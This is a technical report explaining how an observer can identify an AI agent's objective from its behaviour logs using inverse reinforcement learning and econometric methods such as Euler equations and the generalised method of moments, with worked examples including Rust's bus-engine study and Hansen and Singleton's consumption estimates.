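# Identifying an AI agent's objective from observed behaviour without modelling its full environment

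## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Identifying an agent's objective from its behaviour means inferring what it was trying to achieve from what it did, assuming that it chose well by its own standards. Econometricians have done this with consumers, investors and firms for more than four decades. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000 under the name inverse reinforcement learning. Most methods in both fields need a complete model of the agent's environment. A smaller group of methods needs much less, which matters for AI systems because nobody can build a complete model for an agent that browses the web or edits a large codebase.

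At each step, an AI agent fixing a bug can either submit its patch or keep working by reading another file, running another test or revising the patch. An observer reads the log to learn how the agent weighs the chance of a working patch against the compute and time that more work would take. If the agent submits after three steps, it may care little whether the patch works, or something in the second file may have convinced it that the patch was already right. The log can look the same in both cases because it records the agent's steps but not everything the agent knows.

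Some vocabulary makes the problem precise. The *observer* is the person who infers the objective, and usually knows less than the agent does. The *state* is everything at a given step that bears on the agent's rewards and on what happens next, including what the agent knows: in the example, the draft patch, the test results so far and the remaining budget. An *action* is one of the options open in that state. The *reward function* r(s, a) attaches a number to taking action a in state s; economists call it utility or payoff. In the example it might give 1 for submitting a patch that works, 0 for submitting one that fails, and −c for each further step, and the observer is after c. (A reward function in this sense is whatever numerical objective accounts for the agent's choices. It need not be the signal that developers used in training.) The *discount factor* β, a number between 0 and 1, sets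 how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The standard assumption is that the agent follows the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

The remaining term is the *environment model*, a full account of how all the states relevant to the agent evolve and what the agent knows about them. Its core is a set of transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses this framework, called a Markov decision process, to survey the econometric and machine-learning work side by side, and shows that the two fields independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

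An observer can fail to learn an agent's objective because there is too little data, or because even unlimited data would not settle the question. More logs fix the first problem, and getting the best answer out of a limited number of logs is called *estimation*. The second problem is a failure of *identification*, the property that unlimited data would narrow the unknown to one value, or at least to a set of values. For example, a reward function equal to zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so "the agent wants nothing" fits any log. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they called this degeneracy, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal, the key issue. Some of that set comes from potential shaping, which changes the reward function without changing which choices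 are best. No estimator can repair a failure of identification, but an estimator will still return a number, which can mislead the observer.

### Solving the agent's whole problem

The direct way to recover a reward function is to write down a model of the environment, guess a reward function, work out what an agent with that reward would do, and adjust the guess until the prediction matches the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the task this way, with the dynamics given, the trajectories perfectly observed, and only the reward missing. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, describes most algorithms for this task as a loop of two coupled steps.

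The expensive part is working out what the agent would do. A good action now depends on what the agent can expect later, which depends on what it will do later, and so on. Dynamic programming handles this regress with one equation for the value V(s) of being in state s:

V(s) = the maximum over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. The unknown V appears on both sides of the equation, so the observer has to solve for every state at once and repeat this for each candidate reward.

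*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) is the classic econometric version of this problem. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. His decision is similar in structure to that of the AI agent, which at each step either carries on or submits. Rust wanted to estimate the costs Zurcher had in mind, including the customer goodwill lost after a breakdown, which does not appear in any ledger. He used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate how mileage accumulates. He then searched for the costs that made the recorded replacements most probable, solving Zurcher's decision problem for each set of costs he tried.

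The same study has a neat illustration of the difference between identification and estimation. In Rust's simplest model, Zurcher replaces an engine as soon as its mileage passes a fixed threshold. All of his behaviour then boils down to one number, the threshold, and one number can pin down at most one cost parameter. Another ten years of records would measure the threshold more sharply and still leave a second parameter undetermined. (The records contradicted that model anyway: mileage at replacement ran from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust concluded that Zurcher must be acting on information about the engines that the odometer does not show, and built such information into the model.)

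Rust needed about four minutes on an IBM PC to evaluate one set of costs, with mileage divided into 90 brackets. Computers have improved a great deal since, but the size of the problem grows faster than they do as variables are added. If an observer divides each of d variables into N brackets, there are N to the power d states, so ten brackets for each of twenty variables make 10²⁰. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty because each step of the search over rewards requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, according to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

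Computation may be a smaller obstacle than not knowing what each action leads to. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, so scale alone does not rule the approach out. But an observer with a road map knows where each turn leads, and often the observer has no equivalent of the map. Newer "model-free" methods use the recorded transitions instead of an explicit p, which helps, but they still have to learn the value of everything that follows each action. They also generally assume that the recorded state includes everything the agent knew, apart from noise of a specified form.

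That assumption is hard to defend for an agent that has read forty files. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) stresses that behaviour depends on the dynamics as well as on the reward. A mistake about one can therefore lead to a mistake about the other. If the observer's model omits a test suite that becomes available at step twenty, an agent working towards that step will appear to value the work itself.

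### Checking only the margin

The alternative starts from the fact that no small feasible change can improve on the best available choice. This is the *first-order condition*. The observer picks which change to examine, and so can pick one whose effects die out quickly.

The agent fixing the bug can submit now, or take exactly one more step and then submit. Both plans end in submission, so an observer can compare them without modelling what might happen in later steps. Suppose that the patch has a 0.70 chance of working now, that one more step would raise the chance to 0.76, and that discounting over one step is negligible. An agent that submits now shows that it values avoiding that step at least as much as a 0.06 increase in the chance of a working patch.

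This bounds the cost of a step in only one direction. An agent that continues may do so for the sake of the next step or the five after it, so its choice does not give nearly as simple an upper bound on that cost. Rust warned that yes-or-no decisions rarely yield a first-order condition convenient for estimation. Later work avoided this problem by using the probabilities with which an agent takes each action. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Linear IV regression estimators for structural dynamic discrete choice models*, build estimators of this kind that do not require the observer to model everything the agent knows.

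Choices of *how much* are easier, because for them the condition holds as an equality. Suppose the agent decides how many tests to run at each step, and each extra test in a step costs more compute than the one before. Let w be the cost to the agent, in the same units, of getting a test result one step later. The observer wants to find w. Moving one test from this step to the next saves the cost of the last test in this step, but adds w and the cost of one more test in the next step. Everything after the next step cancels out of the comparison, because by then the agent has run the same tests and knows the same things either way. If the agent has chosen well, the saving equals the expected addition. Economists call a condition that links neighbouring periods in this way an *Euler equation*.

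The only remaining unobserved quantity is the agent's expectation of the next step's cost. Suppose the last test in this step costs 5 units in every run, while the cost in the next step is 3 in half of the runs and 5 in the other half. The next step's average cost is 4, so w is 1 (again ignoring discounting). If the agent could tell in advance which kind of run it was in, it would postpone tests in the low-cost runs until the last one in this step cost 4, against 3 in the next. In the high-cost runs it would bring tests forward until the costs were 6 and 5. The gap would be 1 in both kinds of run, so the average would still be 1. The observer therefore gets the right value of w without knowing whether the agent foresaw the change.

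If the gain from a small change averages to zero given everything the agent knows, it also averages to zero given any part of what it knows, so there is no need to model the agent's information. An average over the data can replace the agent's own expectation, provided that the agent's expectations match the probabilities that generate the data. Economists call this strong assumption *rational expectations*. The example also kept w the same in every run. If w had varied in ways that only the agent could see, a plain average might have given the wrong answer, with an error that depends on the kind of disturbance.

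### Doing something without having to do everything

The general idea comes from the economist Lars Peter Hansen. His Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (Hansen, 2013), places his work in a tradition of "doing something without having to do everything". This tradition studies *partially specified models*, which state some of the relations that govern an economy and leave the others open. The full treatment of rational expectations, to which Hansen also contributed, requires a researcher to specify correctly what investors know, and he remarks that it is often unclear what that should be. He instead keeps one relation, an investor's first-order condition, and leaves the rest of the economy unspecified. He estimates such models with the generalised method of moments (GMM).

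*Lars Hansen's Nobel* (Cochrane, 2013) gives an example that shows why an economist might want to leave part of a model unspecified. Suppose that consumers smooth their spending over time, and that an economist completes the model with a simple equation in which this year's income depends on last year's plus a surprise. The completed model implies that changes in spending line up perfectly with income surprises. No real data do that, so a formal test rejects the complete model. But the rejection is almost no evidence about whether consumers smooth their spending, because it comes from the income equation, which leaves out some of what people know about their own prospects. The economist Robert Hall had dropped the income equation and tested only whether anything known beforehand predicts changes in spending. If consumers plan well, nothing should. Cochrane counts this as the first test of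 part of a model that leaves the rest unspecified.

Hansen notes that a partially specified model typically cannot be solved for how the economy will evolve, and that using one limits the questions a researcher can answer. Likewise, an observer might learn how an AI agent trades off effort against quality and still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because that would require a model of the environment.

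Even without a full model of the environment, the observer must know what the small change does. In the test example, that meant knowing what resources a test uses and that the postponement leaves the agent in the same position one step later. In the submission example, it meant knowing that one more step would raise the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.76. An observer who wrongly put the second figure at 0.85 would conclude that the agent values avoiding a step at least as much as a 0.15 gain in the chance of success. More submission logs would not correct this mistake, because each log ends at submission and does not show what another step would have achieved. Runs in which the agent continued are a doubtful substitute, since it may have continued precisely because it knew that those patches were likely to fail and easy to improve.

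This difficulty is milder for Hansen's investors. The small change in their case is to spend a dollar less today, invest it in a stock and spend the proceeds later, and the return on that dollar can be found in published market data. There is no published return for one more step of debugging, so the observer has to assume it or measure it, for instance by making the agent keep working after it has tried to submit.

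## Deciding what part of the objective to recover

Even if the observer had a perfect environment model, and knew what one more step of debugging would have achieved in every run, many different reward functions would fit the agent's behaviour equally well. Some parts of the objective therefore cannot be recovered from a log of any length, so the observer has to decide which part to recover before estimating anything.

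### Different rewards, same behaviour

Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state. To the reward for taking action a in state s, add

βE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the states that might come next. The addition changes no best choice. This is *potential shaping*, with Φ as the *potential*, a result that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace to a 1999 paper by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell.

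For example, suppose a world has two states, A and B, and an agent can stay or move at each step. The agent gains 1 for each step it stays in B and loses 2 when it moves from A to B. Let β = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Action | Actual reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | −2 | +9 | 7 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

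Under both reward columns, the agent goes to B and stays, although the columns seem to describe different objectives. The actual reward penalises the journey to B and rewards each step spent there. The new one rewards the journey, gives nothing for staying in B, and heavily penalises leaving. The expected total starting from A is also the same: −2 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 7 under the actual reward, and 7 at once under the new one.

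This works because the added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the next adds β²Φ(s₂) − βΦ(s₁), so Φ(s₁) drops out, as does every later potential. Over an infinite run, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is fixed by the starting state and unaffected by the agent's actions.

If half of the attempts to move from A to B fail, the average potential after an attempt is 5 instead of 10, so the added term is 4.5 instead of 9. An observer who still added 9 would make the reward for each attempt 4.5 too high, which could turn an agent with no preferences into one that keeps trying to reach B. The set of equivalent rewards depends on how states evolve, so an observer without an environment model cannot list the candidates or choose among them.

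The observer can avoid this problem by recovering only quantities that are the same for every reward in the set. Two plans that start in the same state and reach the same state at the same time accumulate the same total of added terms, so the difference between their rewards does not depend on Φ. Under the actual reward, going from A to B and straight back yields 2 less than waiting in A for two steps. The difference is the same under the new reward, where the trip yields 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2. Postponing a test by one step allowed a comparison of this kind, so the observer could recover w, the penalty for the delay, without determining the rest of the reward function.

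### What unlimited data would determine

Cao and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the single best action reveals very little about its reward. For example, a reward that assigns the same positive number to the chosen action in every state and zero to all other actions would fit the behaviour. Agents that vary their choices are more informative, because an action chosen 51% of the time is presumably only slightly better than the only alternative.

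Economists attribute this variation to *unobserved reward shocks*, things that the agent sees and cares about but the observer does not see. Machine-learning researchers usually attribute it to a bonus that the agent receives for randomising, measured by the entropy of its choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts imply identical behaviour if the shocks are independent draws from a particular distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution) and the bonus has the matching weight. Either way,

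log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)] − V(s)

where π(a | s) is the *choice probability*, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. V(s) is the value of the state, now including the shocks or the bonus. The size of the random component sets the unit in which r is measured.

The observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting. On the right, both r and V are unknown, and Cao and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour does not constrain V. For any function V, solving the equation for r gives a reward function that generates exactly the observed probabilities, and only reward functions obtained this way do so. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that gives every action some probability. It also assumes that the observer already knows the transition probabilities, β and the size of the random component, so even this knowledge does not determine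 the reward.

With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to recover. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the observer can estimate only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities from the log, n fewer than the number of rewards. In the two-state example, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities.

Kang credits the econometric version of this result to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that, for given transitions and β, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by a shaping term. They also proved that if the observer knows the reward of one action in every state, then the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and β determine all the other rewards.

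To prove this, let a₀ be the known action and let its reward be zero. The equation above then becomes V(s) = βE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀ | s), where the average is over the states that follow a₀. This gives one equation and one unknown, V(s), for each state, and the system has exactly one solution because β is below 1. The observer can then use V to calculate every other reward.

### What it costs to get a unique answer

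Econometricians most often fix the reward of one action at zero. In the two-state example, suppose the observer sets the reward for staying to zero in both states. Only one reward function in the equivalent set satisfies this, and the last column of the table shows it. The observer then concludes that the agent's reward for moving to B is 7, when its true reward is −2.

Kang describes this device as a normalisation rather than a restriction, while Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, warn that it is not innocuous. Both statements can be true. Fixing one action's reward rules out no pattern of choices, so no log from this environment could disprove it. But the other recovered numbers depend on this convention, and a reader can easily forget that and take the 7 as a fact about the agent. Outside information is better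 where it exists. Hao and colleagues mention two studies by Kalouptsidi that avoided the normalisation by using external data on firms' market entry costs and the scrap value of their assets.

Another approach is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and to estimate the weights. This works unless some combination of the features is a shaping term. Suppose that the features are staying in B, arriving in B and leaving B. Weights of −1, 9 and −10 on these features produce the shaping term in the table. Adding any multiple of these weights leaves behaviour unchanged, so the observer cannot identify the true weights from behaviour. If the observer drops "leaving B" from the list, the two remaining weights are identified, but this assumes that the agent receives no reward or penalty for leaving. If that assumption is false, the estimates of the other two weights will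 be wrong.

Software may not flag the problem. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error in estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of recorded runs. It measures that error by the curvature of the function that the estimator minimises. Changing the weights in a direction where this function is flat affects neither the fit nor the measured error. An observer should therefore look for flat directions before trusting any individual weight.

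A popular restriction in machine learning lets the reward depend on the state but not on the action. It removes the ambiguity in the two-state example, but would also rule out a penalty for moving. Kang examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which relies on this restriction and trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. Even with the restriction, the method recovers the reward only if the environment has no randomness, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. An agent working on the open web is unlikely to meet all these conditions.

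An observer may also know of a variable that affects the agent's choices without affecting its current reward. Suppose that in some runs the agent knows that a full test suite will arrive at the next step. This may well change what it does now, though the immediate reward for reading a file is the same either way. Differences in behaviour between the two kinds of run must then come from expected future reward. Such an *exclusion restriction* limits how the potential can vary with the excluded variable. It does not rule out potentials that ignore that variable, unless the variable also changes how the rest of the state evolves. The observer has to justify the exclusion from knowledge of the task, since a single restriction may leave nothing to test it against.

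### Watching the agent in more than one environment

More varied data can do some of the work of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that two logs identify the reward up to an added constant if the agents share the same reward function but face sufficiently different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. In the two-state example, a second log from a world where half of the moves to B fail would be enough to rule out the last column of the table. (The constant usually does not matter. In the bug-fixing example the observer can fix it as well, because the agent earns nothing after it submits.)

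Two environments are "sufficiently different" exactly when they supply 2n − 1 independent equations, where n is the number of states, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They tested this on a grid of 100 cells where a random move replaced the chosen one 40% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward up to a constant.

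The count requires transition probabilities for both environments, which the observer in this report lacks. Estimates may not be good enough, because a small error can make redundant equations look independent. To allow for this, Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin that grows with the estimation error. The method also assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. If an AI agent interprets its instructions differently in testing than in deployment, pooling the two logs could give a reward function that doesn't describe its objective in either environment.

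Some parts of an agent's reward stay hidden no matter how many environments we observe it in. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward can never be identified when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions. An agent may like sunny days, but its choices never reveal this if no action can bring them about.

Rewards that change over time are even harder to identify, because a new potential can be added at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the reward function that switches least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. Their algorithm for minimising switches is exact and runs in polynomial time. But preferring fewer switches is a rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well, and it will choose wrongly if the agent's objective changes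 often.

### The discount factor

The discussion so far has assumed that β is known, but it usually is not. An agent that cares little about the future can behave like a patient one with different rewards. Hao and colleagues note that most empirical studies fix β at an annual value between 0.9 and 0.99, although several that estimated it found values below 0.9. For an AI agent that works in steps of a few seconds, there is no conventional value to use.

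Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed in 2020 how an exclusion restriction can help. If two situations have the same current reward but different futures, we can infer how much the agent cares about the future from the difference in its behaviour. In an invented example, two of Zurcher's buses would cost the same to keep running this month, but one has an easier route and will start next month with less wear. Zurcher would replace the engine of the bus with less wear next month with probability 0.2, and the other bus's engine with probability 0.5.

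Replacement costs the same for both buses and leaves them identical, so any difference in their value next month must be reflected in how reluctant Zurcher is to replace each engine. Under the extreme value assumption, the difference is log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the log-odds of keeping the engine this month are 0.83 higher for the bus on the easier route, β is 0.83/0.92, or about 0.9.

The answer is this simple because, after replacement, the past stops affecting the state within one step. This is an example of *finite dependence*, which means that two different actions can be followed by sequences of actions that lead to the same distribution of later states. Without finite dependence, the equation for β is a polynomial whose degree can be as high as the number of states, and several values of β may solve it.

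Hao and colleagues extend the approach to weaker assumptions about the shape of the reward function. They fix one action's reward at zero and study a simulated firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market, with 18 states and a true β of 0.95. They recover the true β when they assume only that the cost of entry does not vary with market conditions, but can only narrow it to between 0.1 and 0.95 when they assume only that profit rises with productivity. These calculations use the exact choice probabilities, so they concern only identification, and estimates from a real log would also have sampling error.

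### Matching the target to the use

For an audit, relative weights may be enough. An operator might want to know how much another step must raise the chance of a working patch before the agent will take it. This threshold is a ratio of two weights, so the unit set by the random component cancels. If the operator would want the agent to take a step that adds 0.02 to the chance of success, but the agent requires 0.06, the operator can tell that the agent stops too early by their standards without recovering the rest of the reward function.

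Other audit questions are harder than they look, such as whether an agent values extra permissions for their own sake or only for what they make possible later. The answer depends on how much of an action's appeal comes from current reward and how much from future value, and Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in a single environment is not enough to determine this. An auditor would need a second environment, perhaps one in which the permissions have no later use, or a restriction that can be defended on other grounds.

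Predicting behaviour in a new environment asks for more again, and here a wrong normalisation can do damage. Return to the observer who set the reward for staying to zero and so recovered the last column of the table:

- If somebody imposes a toll of 8 on moving from A to B, the prediction is correct. The agent now pays 10 for a future worth 9, so it stays in A. The observer calculates 7 − 8 = −1 and predicts the same.
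- If somebody halves the cost of the move, the agent becomes keener to go. The observer, who sees a gain of 7 and no cost, halves the gain and predicts that the agent will be less keen.
- If B changes so that an agent which stays there for a step then finds itself back in A, each visit costs 2 and yields 0.9, so the agent stops going. The observer still sees 7 for every trip and predicts that it will go back and forth forever.

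The toll is harmless because it adds the same known amount to both reward functions and doesn't change the transitions, so the two functions still differ by a shaping term. The same is true of any such addition. Changing the transitions generally breaks the equivalence, because the shaping term depends on the old transitions. Hao and colleagues list Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues among the economists who have analysed how normalisations affect such predictions.

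Predicting behaviour does not always require identifying the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward consistent with the observed environments predicts behaviour correctly in a new one if and only if a log from the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. In their example, a simulated firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. Two environments supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to identify the reward, but the condition for prediction still held in a third environment with far more volatile productivity. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, they identified the weights exactly.

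All these predictions require solving the agent's whole problem again, which an observer who has only compared plans at the margin cannot do. Even to make the prediction about the toll, the observer has to know that the agent can stay in B indefinitely, because that makes the future worth 9.

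## Continuous choices: deriving and estimating an Euler equation

An agent that postpones a test by one step soon reaches the same state it would have reached without the delay, so an observer comparing the two choices can ignore the rest of the run. The same comparison works for any agent that divides a budget over time. Economists have mostly applied it to households deciding how much to spend and save, but the budget could also be compute credits.

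### Shifting a little spending

Suppose an agent spends cₜ in period t and receives the reward u(cₜ). More spending always brings more reward, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. Anything the agent does not spend grows by a factor of Rₜ₊₁, the *gross return*, before the next period. With a gross return of 1.21, each unit saved becomes 1.21 units. The agent may not know the return in advance.

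Now let the agent spend a tiny amount ε less than it planned, carry it forward, and spend the proceeds in the next period on top of whatever it would have spent then. After that, its budget is exactly what it would have been. The change costs ε × u′(cₜ) now, where u′ is the *marginal reward*, the reward per unit from spending slightly more. In the next period it brings ε × Rₜ₊₁ × u′(cₜ₊₁), which the agent discounts by β. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, the agent should make the change. If it were smaller, the agent should do the opposite and spend slightly more now. An agent that has chosen well can gain from neither, so

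u′(cₜ) = βE[Rₜ₊₁ u′(cₜ₊₁) | what the agent knows at t]

This is the Euler equation for the problem.

Dynamic programming gives the same equation and shows why an observer doesn't need to model the distant future. Let V(W) be the value of having a budget W. The first-order condition for spending is then u′(cₜ) = βE[Rₜ₊₁V′(Wₜ₊₁)]. Computing V would require a model of everything that could happen later. But at the best choice, the agent is indifferent between spending one more small unit and keeping it, so an extra unit of budget in the next period is worth u′(cₜ₊₁), whatever comes afterwards. Substituting u′(cₜ₊₁) for V′(Wₜ₊₁) removes V from the condition.

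The agent's future income drops out too, along with all later returns and the number of periods left. The return on the amount shifted is the only fact about the environment that stays in the equation. If the agent can carry its budget forward in several ways, each has its own return and its own Euler equation. QuantEcon's *Estimating Euler Equations by Generalized Method of Moments*, an online lecture with code, notes that the equation holds for every asset the agent trades, provided no limit on its holdings binds and trading costs nothing.

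Writing the reward as u(c) also assumes that the agent gets no reward from holding unspent budget. If it did, carrying ε forward would itself bring some reward, and the equation would need another term. An observer unwilling to assume this faces the same difficulty as the auditor asking about permissions, because behaviour in one environment does not show whether the agent values reserves themselves or only what they can buy.

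### Two returns, two unknowns

To get numbers out of the equation, the observer can give the marginal reward a formula with an unknown parameter. The usual choice is u′(c) = c^(−ρ), where ρ sets how quickly extra spending loses its appeal. At ρ = 2, doubling the agent's spending cuts its marginal reward to a quarter. If there is no risk, the Euler equation becomes

cₜ₊₁ / cₜ = (βR)^(1/ρ)

so a patient agent facing a high return lets its spending grow, and a high ρ makes it keep its spending smooth.

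Suppose that the observer sees spending grow by a factor of 1.0721 when the return is 1.21, and by a factor of 0.9747 (a fall of about 2.5%) when the return is 1.00. Taking logarithms of both sides gives ρ × log(growth) = log β + log R, so the two observations give

ρ × 0.0697 = log β + 0.1906

ρ × (−0.0256) = log β + 0

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ρ × 0.0953 = 0.1906, so ρ = 2. Putting this back into the second line gives log β = −0.0513, so β = 0.95. The observer has recovered both parameters without knowing how long the budget had to last or what the agent planned to do with the rest of it. (With only one of the two returns, there would be one equation for two unknowns.)

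### From an expectation to an average

Once there is risk, the Euler equation contains an expectation that only the agent could report. To replace it with something observable, first divide both sides by u′(cₜ), which the agent knows at t. The expected value of βRₜ₊₁(cₜ₊₁/cₜ)^(−ρ) is then 1. What actually happens will differ from this by

eₜ₊₁ = βRₜ₊₁(cₜ₊₁/cₜ)^(−ρ) − 1

Here e is the agent's *forecast error*, the gap between what happened and what it expected. (If shocks the observer cannot see also affected the agent's reward, e would reflect those too.) Under rational expectations, e averages to zero given everything the agent knew at t.

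The observer knows less than the agent did. But as in the test example, an error that averages to zero given everything the agent knew also averages to zero given any part of it. This is the *law of iterated expectations*.

Now take any variable zₜ that the agent knew when it chose and that the observer can also see, such as last period's return. Since the agent already knew zₜ, multiplying the error by it still gives an average of zero:

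E[eₜ₊₁ zₜ] = 0

This is a *moment restriction*, and zₜ is an *instrument*. The observer can replace the expectation with an average over the log and look for the values of ρ and β that bring this average close to zero. The number 1 is always a valid instrument, and using it gives the plain average of the errors.

The two-return example shows that the plain average of the errors is not enough to identify both parameters. Suppose that both returns occur equally often and the observer tries the wrong values ρ = 1 and β = 0.928. The error is +0.048 when the return is 1.21 and −0.048 when it is 1.00, so the plain average is zero. The agent knew each return in advance, so the return is a valid instrument. Multiplying each error by the return gives an average of (0.048 × 1.21 − 0.048 × 1.00)/2, or 0.005. Both averages are zero only at ρ = 2 and β = 0.95.

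A return that the agent learns only after choosing helps to cause the forecast error, so it cannot serve as an instrument. It is easier to use such a return by accident when the agent shifts spending over several periods, because a three-period return that starts before the decision can end after it. Errors from overlapping periods are also correlated. When QuantEcon simulated a three-period version, each error had a correlation of 0.68 with the next and 0.36 with the one after that, although the simulated agent made no mistakes. The observer has to allow for this correlation when calculating how precise the averages are.

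Functions of a valid instrument are also valid instruments, so there is no limit to how many can be constructed. Chernozhukov and Fernandez-Val (2017), in *Euler Equations, Nonlinear GMM, and Other Adventures*, advise choosing instruments that will reveal wrong parameter values and keeping their number small relative to the sample size.

### More restrictions than unknowns

Let θ stand for the unknown parameters, here ρ and β, and let g(θ) be the list of sample averages, one for each instrument. With two instruments, the observer can usually find a θ that makes both averages exactly zero. With more than two, sampling noise will generally keep some of them away from zero even at the true parameters. The observer therefore chooses the θ that minimises

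g(θ)ᵀ W g(θ)

where W is a matrix of weights. If W is the identity matrix, this is just the sum of the squared averages. This is the generalised method of moments.

The theory comes from *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators* (Hansen, 1982), which proves that the estimate converges to the true parameters as the data accumulate. The proof requires some technical conditions and two substantive ones: the process that generates the data must not drift over time, and the moment restrictions must hold at the true parameters and nowhere else. The estimate converges for many choices of W, but it is most precise when W = S⁻¹, where S is the covariance matrix of the moments, because noisy averages then count for less. Since S depends on the unknown parameters, the observer can estimate θ with simple weights, use the result to estimate S, and then estimate θ again with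 W = S⁻¹.

The test-running agent gives an example with one unknown, the cost w of getting a test result one step later. Suppose that the agent knew from the start whether it was working in a small or a large codebase. The observer can then estimate w separately for each:

| Codebase | Estimate of w | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Large | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The best weights are proportional to one over the squared standard error, so the small codebases count four times as much and the combined estimate is 0.92. Weighting the two equally would give 1.1.

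The example has two restrictions and only one unknown, so there is a surplus restriction left over to test. Hansen's test statistic is the minimised criterion multiplied by the number of observations T:

J = T g(θ̂)ᵀ S⁻¹ g(θ̂)

where θ̂ is the estimate. If all the restrictions are true, J follows approximately a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of restrictions minus the number of parameters. In the example, the two estimates lie 1.2 and 2.4 standard errors from 0.92, so J = 1.44 + 5.76 = 7.2. With one degree of freedom, J exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time if the restrictions are true, so the observer should doubt that a single w fits both kinds of run.

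Delay may really be worse for the agent in large codebases, or the agent may have consistently misjudged what the next test would cost there. Chernozhukov and Fernandez-Val stress that a rejection does not show which part of the model is wrong. They also argue that a rejected model can still be useful, and point out that traders price options with the Black-Scholes formula although tests reject its basic version. A low J does not prove that the restrictions are true either.

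### Hansen and Singleton's test

Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, used the method to estimate the preferences of American consumers. They treated the whole country as one consumer whose marginal reward follows the power formula, and used monthly data on spending per person and stock returns from February 1959 to December 1978. Their instruments were a constant and past values of consumption growth and the return, going back one, two, four or six months.

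The table gives their results for spending on nondurable goods and a stock index that weights companies by market value. QuantEcon reproduces these figures from a correction published in 1984. The p-value is the chance of a J at least this large if the model is true.

| Months of past data | ρ (standard error) | β | J | Surplus restrictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 (0.78) | 0.9976 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.23 |
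| 2 | 0.58 (0.71) | 0.9975 | 5.82 | 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.66 (0.69) | 0.9978 | 7.92 | 7 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.96 (0.64) | 0.9985 | 10.52 | 11 | 0.48 |

The estimates of the discount factor are precise, with a standard error of 0.0027 in every row, and correspond to 0.97 or 0.98 a year. The estimates of ρ are much less precise. In the last row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.2, so the result is consistent with both a consumer who does not care about risk and one with ρ = 2.

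The small sample explains much of this. QuantEcon tried the estimator on 5,000 months of simulated data with a true ρ of 2, and got estimates between 2.08 and 2.10 with standard errors of about 0.15. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with Hansen and Singleton's 239 months the simulation would give a standard error of about 0.7, close to theirs. QuantEcon also repeated the original study with slightly different stock-return data and got similar results, with ρ between 0.54 and 1.20.

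Data from other countries can be even less informative. *The Hansen Singleton analysis* (2021), a set of teaching notes, applies the method to 122 quarters of Norwegian data. The estimate implies a ρ of about −6, which would mean Norwegians value an extra krone more the richer they are. But the standard error is 12, so the estimate is compatible with almost any sensible value. The notes use two instruments for two parameters, which leaves no surplus restriction to test.

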